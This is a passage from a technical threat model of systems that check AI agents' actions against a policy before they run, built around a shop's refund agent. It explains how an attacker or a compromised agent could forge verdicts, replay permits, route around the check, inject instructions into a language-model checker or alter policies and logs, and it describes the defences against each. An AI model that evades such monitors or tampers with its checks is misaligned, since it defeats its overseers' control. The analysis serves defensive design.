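# Security threat model for automated policy-verdict systems: forged verdicts, bypassed checks, missed violations and leaked data

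## What is an automated policy-verdict system, and what has to be protected?

An automated policy-verdict system is software that compares content or a proposed action with a policy and returns a verdict of allow, deny or escalate. When it escalates, the system leaves the decision to a person or a stronger check. The policy can be any set of written or coded rules, such as a forum's code of conduct or a company's spending limits. Platforms use these systems to moderate posts, and companies use them to decide who may open which records. Developers now also put them in front of AI agents, which are language models that call software tools to send mail, edit files or move money.

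Such a system can fail in four ways, each at a different point on the path from request to action. Someone can forge the verdict or alter it in transit. The action can happen without a valid check. The checker, the component that compares the item with the policy, can miss a violation. Or the verdict can be right, but the written reason for it can disclose something its reader should not learn.

### A forum post and a refund

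OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open language models built to act as checkers, and one of its examples is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. When a player submits a post, the forum's software sends the text to the checker, then publishes the post, hides it or queues it for a moderator, depending on the verdict. Large platforms often split the check into two stages because a careful reading is slow. For sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a language model to review against a detailed policy. In some of its recent launches, this kind of reasoning took as much as 16 percent of all computing power. OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check in the background, so the user gets an answer immediately and the company intervenes later if the model finds a violation.

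A late verdict is tolerable for a post that the forum can still take down, but much less useful once money has left an account. Suppose a shop runs an AI support agent, and a customer writes that a 40-euro kettle arrived broken. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to 100 euros to the card that paid and sends everything else to a person. The agent decides to give a refund and calls the payment tool. Before the payment is made, the call goes through the policy enforcement point (PEP), the code that holds an action back until it has a verdict and then obeys it. The enforcement point sends a request to the policy decision point (PDP), the service that runs the checker and issues the verdict.

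*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines the format of such a request. The request contains a subject (the support agent), an action (refund, with the amount among its properties), a resource (the order) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The decision point finds that 40 is below 100 and that the card matches, so it returns "allow". The enforcement point then makes the payment.

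Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, adds a report after the action. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not endorsed by it. The decision point stores a record of the permit (an allow verdict that the enforcement point must hold before it acts) before releasing it, and the enforcement point sends back exactly one outcome. If the payment provider never answers, the enforcement point reports a timeout and must not simply retry, because the first refund may have gone through. A protocol of this kind can make the uncertainty visible, but removing it requires help from the payment provider, such as a reference number that makes a repeated request count only once.

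Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which an agent can be checked: when it starts and stops, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The refund check belongs immediately before the tool call, while a filter for abusive messages belongs on the input. Microsoft (2026) makes the same distinction in a post on its agent software, with content filters for the text that enters and leaves the model and policy checks for actions. A courteous, harmless message can lead to a forbidden refund, so passing the content filter is only weak evidence that the resulting action complies with policy.

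### The verdict record

The decision point returns more than the word "allow". For the 40-euro refund its record might look like this:

| Field | Value for the refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | allow | The instruction that the enforcement point obeys |
| Action digest | Fingerprint of "refund, 40.00 EUR, order 7316, card that paid" | Ties the verdict to this refund |
| Policy version | refunds, version 12 | Identifies the rules that applied |
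| Reason code | within_limit | Lets software sort and count verdicts |
| Reasoning field | "The amount is under the limit and goes to the original card." | Explains the verdict to a person |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Stops later use |

A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed with a cryptographic hash, that changes when the data change. If someone raises the amount to 400 euros after the verdict, the enforcement point computes a different digest and can refuse the request. This works only if both sides write the request in exactly the same way, since "40" and "40.00" have different digests. *ORPRG Permit Receipts* (Lee, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, therefore computes the digest over one fixed form of the request. An attacker who can replace the whole record can also supply a matching digest, so *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*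 (Farley, 2026), also an individual draft, has the decision maker sign the record. The permit in Saha's worked example, a 40-euro payment, has neither a digest nor a signature. Anyone who holds that permit can use it, and Saha leaves a signed permit that names the exact action to a later revision.

The policy version matters mostly after the verdict, when someone checks whether it was correct. Saha requires the decision point to identify the policy on every entry in the evidence record, which is the stored log of requests, verdicts, policy versions and outcomes. Saha also requires it to keep old policies for as long as entries refer to them. Otherwise, nobody can show that last week's refund was correct under the rules in force at the time.

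Reason codes and the reasoning field explain the same decision to different readers. Saha defines twelve codes, including one for an exhausted budget and one for an action that no policy covers. In a sample record from Agent Policy's *Policy Decision*, a small open project, the result is "ask" and the codes identify the action as a risky shell command that needs human approval. Free text can give a person more detail, but it can also reveal that detail to someone who shouldn't have it. Agent Policy Specification's *PolicyDecision* lets a system leave out the reason for a security-sensitive denial. Gazitt and colleagues show a response with separate reasons for the administrator, who gets the identifier of the failed policy, and the user, who learns only that their privileges are insufficient.

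The expiry limits replay, which is the reuse of a genuine verdict on an occasion it wasn't issued for. In Saha's protocol, a permit can carry a deadline. Once the deadline passes, the permit is void and the decision point releases any budget it had set aside.

For a 140-euro refund, the same fields would hold "escalate" and a code such as over_limit. The record of a 40-euro refund to a different card would also hold "escalate" and a code. The shop's policy contains no outright denials, but they can come from elsewhere. Saha, for example, has the decision point deny any request that it cannot parse. The policy would also allow ten 40-euro refunds in a row, because each is under 100 euros, and no single record would reveal the problem. Capping the total requires keeping track of earlier verdicts, and Saha has the decision point keep running budgets for this purpose.

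### Four kinds of checker

A rule engine is enough for the refund as described. It reads structured fields (the amount, the currency, the card's identifier) and applies coded conditions to them. The same input always gives the same answer. Microsoft notes that general-purpose rule engines don't model an agent's working loop, so the surrounding software has to decide when to consult them and what data to pass to them. If the shop's code doesn't pass on which card paid, the engine can't compare cards. It also can't determine whether the kettle is really broken.

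A trained classifier reads text or other content and returns a label or a score. Developers label thousands of examples as acceptable or not, and training finds the pattern that separates them. OpenAI stresses that the classifier is never given the policy itself. If the forum decides to allow talk of cheating in single-player games, its developers have to retrain the classifier. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but according to Microsoft they often receive isolated text without information about which tool is about to run or what data the agent has already handled.

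A language model used as a checker reads the policy and the content together, then returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The forum can therefore change its rules by editing the policy document. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that the model is too slow and costly to read everything on a large platform. The design is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the content includes text meant to act as an instruction to the model, because the model receives the content and its instructions in the same stream of text.

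A formal verifier checks a proposed action against a set of facts and logical rules to determine whether it would break the rules. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind and others, describes a monitor that suspends a tool call *t*, computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would produce from the current state *s*, and applies the policy to *s′*. If the policy blocks *s′*, the monitor discards the projected state and the tool never runs. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), also a preprint, describes a system that applies its rules to a graph of which actions depend on which earlier information, and evaluates them independently of the agent's reasoning. The graph allows the system to catch a harmless-looking message that draws on a confidential file read ten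 steps earlier.

A verifier with flawless logic can still return a wrong verdict, because many of its facts come from classifiers. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a policy forbids an agent to call an outside service if the call depends on a message containing a company's confidential business information. A classifier gives one earlier message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and another a 0.25 probability. With a cut-off of 0.50 on each message, both count as harmless and the call goes ahead. Yet the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are never both confidential. The preprint's method keeps the probabilities, computes an upper bound on the combined risk and blocks the call if that bound exceeds a single threshold.

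The example ends in a miss (false negative), which is a violation that the checker allows. The opposite error is a false alarm (false positive), a permitted item that the checker flags, such as a valid 40-euro refund that it sends to a person for review because the shop stored the card number in two formats. Judging by the worst case reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Miss rates vary widely with the checker and the attacker.

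### Anderson's three conditions

The idea of a component that stands in front of every action is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. He set three conditions for it:

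1. It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being capable of a proof of correctness.

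Anderson applied the conditions to a real machine, a Honeywell computer with the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not meet the conditions for a monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson noted only that a number of penetration exercises had succeeded.

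In the shop, "always invoked" means that the agent can reach the payment provider only through the payment tool, and not through a general web client, for example. "Tamper-proof" means that nobody can change the limit from 100 to 1,000, or swap the checker, without authority. The rule engine's two comparisons are easily small enough to verify. A language model is too large, since the larger of OpenAI's two models has about 120 billion parameters and no known analysis covers its behaviour on every input. That is a good argument for leaving the 100-euro limit to the rule engine and using the model only for what rules cannot express.

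Anderson also stated plainly that the concept presupposes that the system has identified its users, that someone guards the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. In more recent work, Solko-Breslin and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor, change the policy, or influence how often the classifiers behind the monitor fail. The last assumption is a strong one wherever a customer writes the text that the classifier reads. Their guarantee covers only the step from facts to verdict, so the operator still has to secure the rest.

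The "always invoked" requirement means that designers must also decide what happens when no verdict comes because the decision point has crashed or the network is down. The system can refuse the action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open. Saha recommends failing closed and forbids failing open as a default, with a middle course in which the enforcement point follows a stored list of low-risk permissions. Failing closed lets anyone who can overload the decision point stop every refund in the shop, but failing open would let the same person get refunds paid with no check.

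### Attackers, failures and STRIDE

What an attacker can do to the refund depends on which part of the system they can touch.

- The author of the content touches only the text. In the shop this is the customer, who may word a complaint so that the agent, or a language model acting as checker, treats part of it as an instruction.
- A misled or compromised agent chooses the tool and fills in the request. It can name a different card, give a false justification or look for a way around the check. Saha forbids the decision point to let a request's own claim about its origin affect the verdict.
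- Someone on the network between the enforcement point and the decision point can rewrite the request before the check, turn a deny into an allow on the way back, or copy a permit and use it again. Gazitt and colleagues call this connection the most sensitive one in the architecture.
- An insider can edit the rules or the logs. Saha's protocol keeps the credential that asks for verdicts apart from the one that approves actions and reloads the policy.
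- A reader of the reasons may need nothing beyond ordinary use. Gazitt and colleagues warn that someone could send a large number of requests to work out the policy. In the shop, a series of refund requests for rising amounts would locate the 100-euro limit.

Some designers treat the policy itself as a secret. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a verdict that proves an action passed a policy without publishing that policy. Even so, every allow or deny verdict reveals a little about the policy's limits.

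The list of targets omits the enforcement point because most designs trust it. Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point must trust the enforcement point, and Saha's protocol does not defend against an enforcement point that submits a 40-euro refund and pays out 400. Where the enforcement point runs therefore matters, because an agent that can execute arbitrary code may be able to reach it if the two share a process.

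| Failure | Place in the flow | Property it breaks | In the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered verdict | Between the decision point and the enforcement point, or in the rules and records behind the verdict | Integrity: the verdict is the one that the proper policy produced for this action | Someone changes "escalate" to "allow" on a 400-euro refund |
| Bypassed check | At the enforcement point, or on a route around it | Complete mediation: no action without a valid verdict | The agent pays through another tool |
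| Missed violation | Inside the checker | Correctness: the verdict agrees with the policy | The checker allows a refund to a card that did not pay |
| Leaked data | In the reason, on its way to a reader | Confidentiality: readers learn only what they may know | The reason quotes another customer's record |

Security engineers often sort threats with the STRIDE checklist: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* applies it to software that puts policy checks, identities and logs around AI agents. A forged verdict is spoofing if the attacker poses as the decision point, and tampering if the attacker changes a genuine verdict. Microsoft's entry for tampering covers policies, audit logs and software artefacts, and lists signatures and chained logs among the defences. Repudiation,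 where a user or agent denies having taken an action, becomes possible when the evidence record is incomplete or altered.

A bypassed check is elevation of privilege, because the agent does something outside its authority. Denial of service has the same effect in a system that fails open. Microsoft considers the boundary between agent and tool, which the refund call crosses, to be the riskiest. It also lists four configurations in which its toolkit runs without effective control. Leaked reasons are information disclosure. Microsoft's example of this is an agent that reveals secrets through its tools and messages, but the explanation of a denial can also leak information and is easy to overlook.

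Missed violations fit badly into the six STRIDE categories. The verdict is genuine and unaltered, and the enforcement point obeyed it, but it is wrong. A team can file the result under elevation of privilege, but it could work through all six categories without examining how accurate its checker is. The closest entries in Microsoft's document are among its residual risks, which include policies that are valid in form but too permissive and human approvers who make unsafe decisions under time pressure.

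## How can a verdict be altered between the decision and the action?

The enforcement point and the decision point often run on different machines, so each refund requires one message to request a verdict and another to return it. The money then moves after a pause, which lasts milliseconds if a rule engine decides and may last hours if a person has to approve. An attacker can interfere with either message or exploit the pause, even when the decision point works perfectly.

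### Five attacks on one refund

Suppose the agent asks for a 400-euro refund, which the policy escalates to a person. An attacker on the network changes the amount in the request to 40, so the decision point allows it. The enforcement point still holds the original request and pays 400. In Saha's protocol, the enforcement point cannot detect the change because the response identifies the request and the permit but does not repeat the action. Integrity protection on the channel prevents this attack because the receiver can detect any change to a message in transit. Including a digest of the judged action in the verdict also prevents it, because the enforcement point can compare that digest with the refund it is about to make.

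Changing the answer is even simpler. In the format that Gazitt and colleagues define, a complete verdict can be a single field, "decision": false, and an attacker only has to replace "false" with "true". The format has no third value, so an escalation is also sent as "false", with any further instruction in an optional context field, and the same change defeats it. Channel integrity also protects the answer, provided that each end has proved its identity. Otherwise the attacker can pose as the decision point and write the answer. A signature on the verdict gives the same protection without depending on the channel.

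If the shop's payment service pays out for any program that presents a valid permit, a thief can use a stolen permit without changing it. The thief could read the permit off the network or find it in a carelessly kept log, then present it before its intended recipient does. Encryption protects the permit in transit but not the copy in the log. To prevent misuse of that copy, the permit has to name its intended recipient, and the recipient has to prove its identity when using it. Saha recommends tying each permit to the certificate or cryptographic key of the enforcement point that asked for it.

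A permit's rightful recipient can replay it. If a faulty or compromised agent presents its genuine permit twice, the customer gets 80 euros. The channel, signature and recipient are all in order both times. An expiry only shortens the period in which this works. A unique number on the permit stops the replay if the payment service marks used numbers in a register. Saha makes permits single-use, and the decision point rejects a second report on the same permit. But in Saha's exchange, the decision point receives the permit again only in that report, after the payment, so only the enforcement point can prevent a second payment, by following the single-use rule.

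Raising the amount from 40 to 4,000 euros after approval doesn't require network access either. A compromised agent or an ordinary bug can change the request in memory while the enforcement point waits for its verdict. The action digest catches this if the enforcement point computes it from the order it sends to the payment provider, not from an earlier copy.

Saha covers part of this last case without using a digest. In a worked example, a transfer of 4,000 euros needs a person's approval, after which the enforcement point sends a new request that refers to the approval. The decision point must check that the approval is unexpired, unused and for an equivalent action. If someone has raised the amount since then, the decision point evaluates the request as though it had no approval. There is no similar check after the decision point issues the permit.

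### Issuing and checking a signed verdict

The decision point signs a verdict with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one character of the verdict makes the check fail, and only someone with the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

Farley sets out a signing procedure in detail. Saha lists the fields that a future signed permit should have. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a preprint from a Chinese security company, define how a permit is used up. Combined, their rules would handle the 40-euro refund like this:

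1. The decision point writes the action in one fixed form, with the field names in alphabetical order and no spaces: `{"action":"refund","amount":"40.00","card":"card-that-paid","currency":"EUR","order":"7316"}`.
2. It computes a digest of exactly those bytes.
3. It puts together the verdict: "allow", the action digest, a digest of the refund policy, the name of the enforcement point that may use the permit, a unique number, the time of issue and an expiry five minutes later.
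4. It writes the verdict in the same fixed form and signs the resulting bytes.
5. It enters the unique number in a register as "issued" and sends the verdict with its signature.
6. The enforcement point puts the verdict it received into the fixed form and checks the signature.
7. It checks that it is the named recipient, that the verdict has not expired and that the policy digest matches the policy now in force.
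8. It computes the digest of the refund that it is about to order and compares it with the one in the verdict.
9. It changes the number's entry from "issued" to "used" and orders the payment, as one indivisible step.

If any check fails, no money moves.

The public key in step 6 must come from outside the message. Otherwise an attacker can generate a new key pair, sign a forged verdict with the private key and enclose the public key, and the check will pass. Farley calls such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it creates false confidence. Revision 02 of the draft added the rule against enclosed keys after a public test of revision 01 found the gap.

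The policy digest also needs a fixed procedure. Farley computes a digest of each policy file, lists the digests with the file names in sorted order, and computes a final digest of the list. Joining the files together first would be ambiguous, because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "bc". The policy digest field is optional in Farley's draft, but *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026), an Internet-Draft that builds on it, makes the field mandatory. Comparing the digest with the policy in force is a separate check from verifying the signature. If the shop lowers its limit from 100 euros to 30 at noon, a permit from 11:59 still has a valid signature, but its digest no longer matches the current policy.

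*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), another individual draft, has the recipient recompute the verdict. It covers agents that rely on factual claims, for example when filing a report. The signed message contains the inputs (a label such as "supported", a confidence score and the result of a test with adversarial questions), the resulting "act" or "halt", and a digest of the rules used to derive that result. The recipient fetches the rules, checks their digest, applies them and halts if its result differs. This detects cases where the issuer's software applied the rules wrongly, but not a wrong confidence score, because the recipient uses the issuer's score. To counter inflated scores, Krausz proposes that issuers publish their test data and methods so that recipients can check samples.

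### Why two correct programs can disagree

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. JSON, the text format these designs use, allows many byte sequences for the same data, because the spacing between fields and their order don't affect the meaning. If the decision point signs a verdict with the amount first and the enforcement point rebuilds it with the order number first, verification fails even though nobody has tampered with the verdict. Farley therefore requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that prescribes one layout.

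The standard fixes the layout, but the two programs still have to agree on the data. The number 40.00 becomes 40, but the text "40.00" is unchanged. An omitted field, an empty field and a field with the value "null" also give three different results. Farley requires the first receipt in a chain to omit the link to a predecessor, because an empty or "null" link would change the signature.

Saha's draft requires all amounts of money to be written as text, since ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent most fractions of a euro exactly. Its reference implementation, onedoor, accepted text for an action's cost but wrongly refused it in the action's parameters, including the "40.00" in the draft's example. Saha put off the correction until after a release freeze because it would make onedoor permit actions it had refused.

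Farley's draft shows how hard it is to describe the signed bytes consistently. Two forms of receipt are in use. The signature covers an inner part of the message in the newer form and everything except the signature itself in the older one. A program that applies the wrong rule rejects genuine receipts. Revision 01 contradicted itself on whether to compute a digest before signing. A reviewer of revision 02 then built an independent verifier and found another contradiction about what the signature covers, which Farley resolved in revision 03 of 29 August 2026. Similarly, Krausz's draft defines the rule digest as a hexadecimal string, but its example puts "sha256:" in front of it, so a program that compared the two literally would halt every time.

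Mismatches like these block legitimate refunds but cost the shop no money. Duplicate field names are more dangerous. Suppose a request contains "amount" twice, first as 40 and then as 4,000. Some JSON readers keep the first value and others the last, so the decision point could judge 40 while the payment tool pays 4,000. If both components compute their digest from the raw text, the digests match and the check passes. Gazitt and colleagues recommend that every name occur only once, but they don't require it. It is safer to reject duplicates and compute the digest from the values the program will use.

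### Three designs compared

| | Gazitt and colleagues | Saha | Farley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Final specification, January 2026 | Individual draft, revision 02, September 2026 | Individual draft, revision 03, August 2026 |
| Answer | True or false, with optional context | One of six verdicts, with a permit identifier if the action may proceed | Receipt with one of four decisions |
| Channel | Must be secure; the decision point should authenticate the enforcement point | Must provide encryption, integrity and proof of identity at both ends | Left open |
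| Signature | Optional, with no set format | Planned | Required |
| Digest of the exact action | None | Planned | Optional digest of the tool's input |
| Intended recipient | None | Recommended | None |
| Expiry | No standard field | Deadline, recommended where a budget applies | No field; 24 hours suggested for live use |
| Single use | None | Required | None; implementers may add a unique number |

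Gazitt and colleagues standardise the request for a verdict and the immediate response. On a direct connection, TLS (the encryption behind secure web pages) protects both messages well. In many companies, however, a gateway or proxy decrypts the traffic and passes it on, and TLS does not stop the verdict from being changed there. Gazitt and colleagues suggest signatures for this situation, but the two sides have to agree on the signature format themselves.

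They could also agree to put an expiry in the optional context. This would be fragile, because receivers must ignore fields they don't know, and an enforcement point may, but need not, reject a decision whose context it doesn't understand. An older enforcement point could therefore act on an expired verdict without anyone noticing. Saha treats such conditions more strictly and requires that an enforcement point not perform the action if it doesn't recognize a condition.

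Revision 01 of Saha's draft, dated 20 August 2026, added the channel rules and closed the gap that had let a network attacker rewrite requests, reverse denials and capture permits. Revision 02 excludes two situations from its guarantees: a gateway that sees the decrypted traffic, and a permit that someone stores or forwards outside the protected domain. The enforcement points that come with onedoor configure neither the draft's channel rules nor its tie between a permit and its recipient. The program reserves a reason code for a permit from the wrong sender, but a test confirms that it never issues that code.

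Farley designed receipts mainly as evidence for people who were not present and don't trust the issuer. They have serious gaps as live permits. The draft's action identifier is computed from the agent, the type of action, the required scope and the time, but not the amount, so otherwise identical payments of 40 and 4,000 euros get the same identifier. Farley also bans raw tool arguments from receipts to protect privacy, leaving the optional digest of the tool's input to cover the amount. A separate type of receipt for spending includes the amount and currency, but not the card or the order. Without a unique number in the receipt, a payment service that followed the suggested 24-hour limit and kept no register of its own would accept the same receipt repeatedly throughout that period.

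If the shop runs both ends and connects them directly, Saha's channel requirements are enough to stop the network attacks, and a signature adds fairly little. If a gateway, a queue or another company handles the verdict in transit, the shop needs a signature and an action digest.

### The gap between check and use

A verdict can arrive intact but out of date. While the enforcement point holds a permit, a colleague may refund the same order by hand, or a manager may lower the limit. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The action digest doesn't detect it, because the circumstances have changed but the refund is the same one the decision point evaluated.

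Saha narrows the gap between decision and action by putting a deadline on the permit, and it reserves budget when it makes the decision. If 40 euros remain in the day's budget and two refunds arrive together, only one gets a permit. Saha releases the reserved budget at the deadline, so if a 40-euro refund goes through but its report is lost, the running total is 40 euros too low. Someone who can block reports could use this to push spending past the cap. An encrypted channel would not prevent this, because encryption cannot guarantee delivery.

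Wu and colleagues repeat the check at the moment of use. Their "execution grant" is a permit for one exact action, and using it is called redemption. Write *x* for the action that the decision point judged, *x*ᵣ for the action now presented, and id(*x*) for the digest of an action in its fixed form. Redemption at time *t*ᵣ can succeed only if

- id(*x*ᵣ) = id(*x*), so the action is unchanged;
- the grant's state is ISSUED, so nobody has used or revoked it;
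- *t*ᵣ lies within the grant's period of validity;
- the policy versions, the evidence and the recorded circumstances are the same as at the decision, and the action still satisfies the policy.

If they hold, one transition uses up the grant and carries out the action:

⟨ISSUED, *s*⟩ → ⟨CONSUMED, Δ(*s*, *x*ᵣ)⟩

Here *s* is the state of the protected system before the action, such as the balances of the accounts, and Δ(*s*, *x*ᵣ) is the state after it. The arrow stands for a single indivisible step. A unique number alone doesn't make the step indivisible. If two copies of the payment service receive the same grant at the same moment, both can find the number unused and pay before either records the payment. A second check just before paying shortens the period in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the check, the use of the grant and the effect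 to happen together, for example in one database transaction.

Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to redeem one grant ran at the same time, and exactly one succeeded and produced one effect. Another 100 trials ran a revocation and a redemption at the same time, and every grant ended in a valid state. This shows that the rule can be implemented correctly, but the conditions were easy. The register of grants was held in one program's memory, and the "payment" was a test effect, whereas a real bank's ledger can't take part in a transaction inside the shop's computer. Wu and colleagues say the tests don't show that the implementation is ready for production.

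A drawback of the strict recheck is that any change to the policy, even a correction to a rule about gift cards, invalidates every outstanding grant, and each action then needs a new decision. A change in the recorded circumstances has the same effect. If the shop records the day's refund total, each completed refund invalidates the grants for all refunds still waiting. Reserving budget in advance, as Saha does, avoids the problem with refund totals.

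### Why a protocol cannot guarantee a single payment

Saha separates three guarantees that people often lump together as "exactly once". The first is that a permit authorises at most one attempt. The second is that each request leads to one recorded verdict, and each permit to one recorded outcome. The protocol can provide these two because the decision point and the enforcement point control the records involved. The third, that the customer receives the money once, depends on the payment provider.

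The enforcement point may crash after sending the payment order but before storing the result. When it restarts, it finds a permit with no outcome. As with a provider that never answers, its own records don't show whether the customer has the money, so a retry could pay 80 euros and giving up could pay nothing. Adding another signature or field to the verdict wouldn't help, because the record of whether the payment went through is in the provider's ledger.

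Asking the decision point again doesn't help either, because a repeated request returns the original verdict, which Saha forbids treating as grounds for a second payment. The draft is inconsistent about how the enforcement point would recognise a repeat. It lists a separate verdict called "replay", which means "do not act again", but elsewhere it requires the decision point to return the original verdict unchanged and makes the marker for a repeat optional. A programmer who follows only the second passage could build a decision point that answers a repeated request with what looks like a new permit.

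The reference number that prevents a repeated order from counting twice must also survive the crash. Saha has the enforcement point derive it from the permit by a fixed calculation, which gives the same number after a restart. The permit's own identifier must not serve as a credential at the provider, because the provider would then have to interpret another system's identifier. The method works as long as the provider keeps a record of the reference number. If the provider doesn't offer this, a person has to compare the accounts.

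For the same reason, a signed "allow" does not prove that a payment was made. Farley warns against treating it as proof and provides for a separate receipt after the action.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the decision point's private key issued the verdict, but not that the verdict is right. If the shop's software passes the wrong card number to the rule engine, the decision point signs the wrong "allow" just as it would a correct one. Wu and colleagues state that their profile does not establish that the evidence is true, that the policy is sound or that the payment system carries out the action faithfully.

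Supporting evidence inside a receipt can make this worse. A receipt in Farley's format could name the parcel carrier as having confirmed that the kettle arrived broken, but the issuer wrote the whole receipt, including the carrier's name. The confirmation counts as independent only if the carrier signed it with its own key, and the reader obtained the matching public key elsewhere and knows that the issuer does not control it. Even then, the carrier's signature covers a general statement that does not mention this refund, and the same statement could legitimately appear in many receipts.

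A thief with a copy of the private key can forge a verdict with every field correct: the digest of a 4,000-euro refund, the current policy, the right recipient and an expiry five minutes ahead. Short expiry times don't help, since the thief can sign another verdict. Farley treats every receipt under a stolen key as suspect and advises issuers to publish replacement keys with dates of validity. But the thief can backdate a forged receipt, and only an independent record of time would expose this. If the payment service looks up each number in the register of issued numbers and the thief can't write to that register, the service will find no entry for the forged verdict and stop a live payment. An attacker who controls the decision point can bypass this check too.

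A signed action digest also would not stop a dishonest enforcement point, which Saha's protocol does not defend against, because the enforcement point is the component that compares the digests. Saha notes that no message from the decision point can constrain code that ignores it. The payment provider could check the signed verdict against the order, but it would then have to refuse every order that came without a signed verdict.

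## Can someone change the rules, the checker or the log instead?

A shop manager who is allowed to edit the refund policy can get a fraudulent refund approved without forging a verdict. At 11:58 the manager raises the limit from 100 euros to 5,000. At noon an accomplice asks the support agent for a 4,000-euro refund. The rule engine finds that the amount is below the limit, the decision point signs an "allow", and the shop pays the refund. At 12:03 the manager puts the old limit back. Checking the verdict doesn't expose the fraud, because its signature, recipient and expiry are all in order and its policy digest matches the policy in force at noon.

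A log that stores only verdicts would record this in one line as "noon, allow, within_limit". If it also stored the amount, an auditor could see that 4,000 exceeds today's limit of 100, but not whether the rule engine had failed, someone had altered the log or the limit had been different at noon. Saha warns that an operator who "loosens policy, acts, and restores it leaves nothing behind" in such a record.

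### A policy digest on every entry

Saha's requirements to identify the policy on every log entry and to keep old policies help here. A digest of the policy is a better identifier than a version number, because a manager can overwrite version 12 without changing its number, but the digest would change. If the 100-euro policy has digest A and the 5,000-euro policy has digest B, entries before 11:58 carry A, the noon refund carries B, and entries after 12:03 carry A again. Saha recommends content digests partly because they show when a system has returned to an earlier policy.

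B alone shows only that the policy was different, since nobody can reconstruct a text from its digest. The retained copy shows the 5,000-euro limit. Saha's onedoor program keeps each policy in a table that accepts additions but no changes, and records the digest in every entry. This adds roughly 0.02 milliseconds, or 4 percent, to a cycle of about 0.49 milliseconds, though Saha cautions that the increase is no larger than the normal variation between runs.

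An auditor who has the old policy can rerun the noon request and get the same "allow". Some verdicts also depend on the time and the state of the budgets, so Saha requires the log to preserve those too. Otherwise, a refund that the decision point denied because the day's budget had run out would later look like a mistake.

An auditor outside the company also needs the policy text. Farley suggests that issuers publish it at a web address containing the digest, so anyone can recompute the digest from the text. Publishing a refund policy would also reveal the limit to fraudsters, but Farley allows issuers to share the text privately instead.

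The digest does not stop the refund or show whether the manager had permission to change the limit. Someone who controls the decision point could also label the noon entry as decided under policy A. An auditor who reran policy A on a 4,000-euro refund would get "escalate" and notice the mismatch, unless whoever changed the label had also changed the logged amount to 40 euros.

### Separate credentials for deciding and administering

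Saha requires separate credentials for requesting verdicts and for administration, which includes approving actions and reloading the policy. An attacker who takes over the support agent therefore can't raise the limit.

This does little against the manager, who holds the administrative credential. But two roles are only the minimum. The shop could have one person propose a policy change and another put it into force, with neither able to write to the log. A shop with two employees may not manage even that, and will have to rely more on the log to reveal abuse afterwards.

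### Linking the log entries

A hash chain makes later edits to a log visible by computing each entry's digest from the entry and the digest before it:

h(*i*) = H(h(*i*−1) || entry(*i*))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, || means "followed by", and h(0) is a fixed starting value. *Mandato* (2026), a preprint about signed mandates for AI agents, uses this formula for its record of decisions. The manager's five minutes would give the following chain, with invented and shortened digests:

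| *i* | entry(*i*) | h(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:58, policy changed from A to B | H(h(0) \|\| entry(1)) = 5c1e |
| 2 | 12:00, allow, refund of 4,000 EUR, policy B | H(5c1e \|\| entry(2)) = 91d7 |
| 3 | 12:03, policy changed from B to A | H(91d7 \|\| entry(3)) = e04b |

If the manager changes 4,000 to 40 in the second entry, its digest no longer comes out as 91d7. If the manager also writes in the new digest, the third entry no longer matches, because its digest depends on 91d7. Deleting the second entry or swapping the order also breaks the third. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a preprint on authorization for agents, adds a sequence number to every entry so its verifier can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

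Deleting entries from the end of the log does not break the chain. If the manager removes all three before anyone adds a fourth, the shorter log is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), a preprint on screening genetic designs, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the entry an operator most wants to hide is usually the latest.

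A manager with full write access can also change the second entry and recompute every digest after it. H is a public function, so the new chain passes verification. *BioFirewall* can mix a secret key into the calculation, so that someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't compute valid digests.

### Checkpoints, witnesses and a second record

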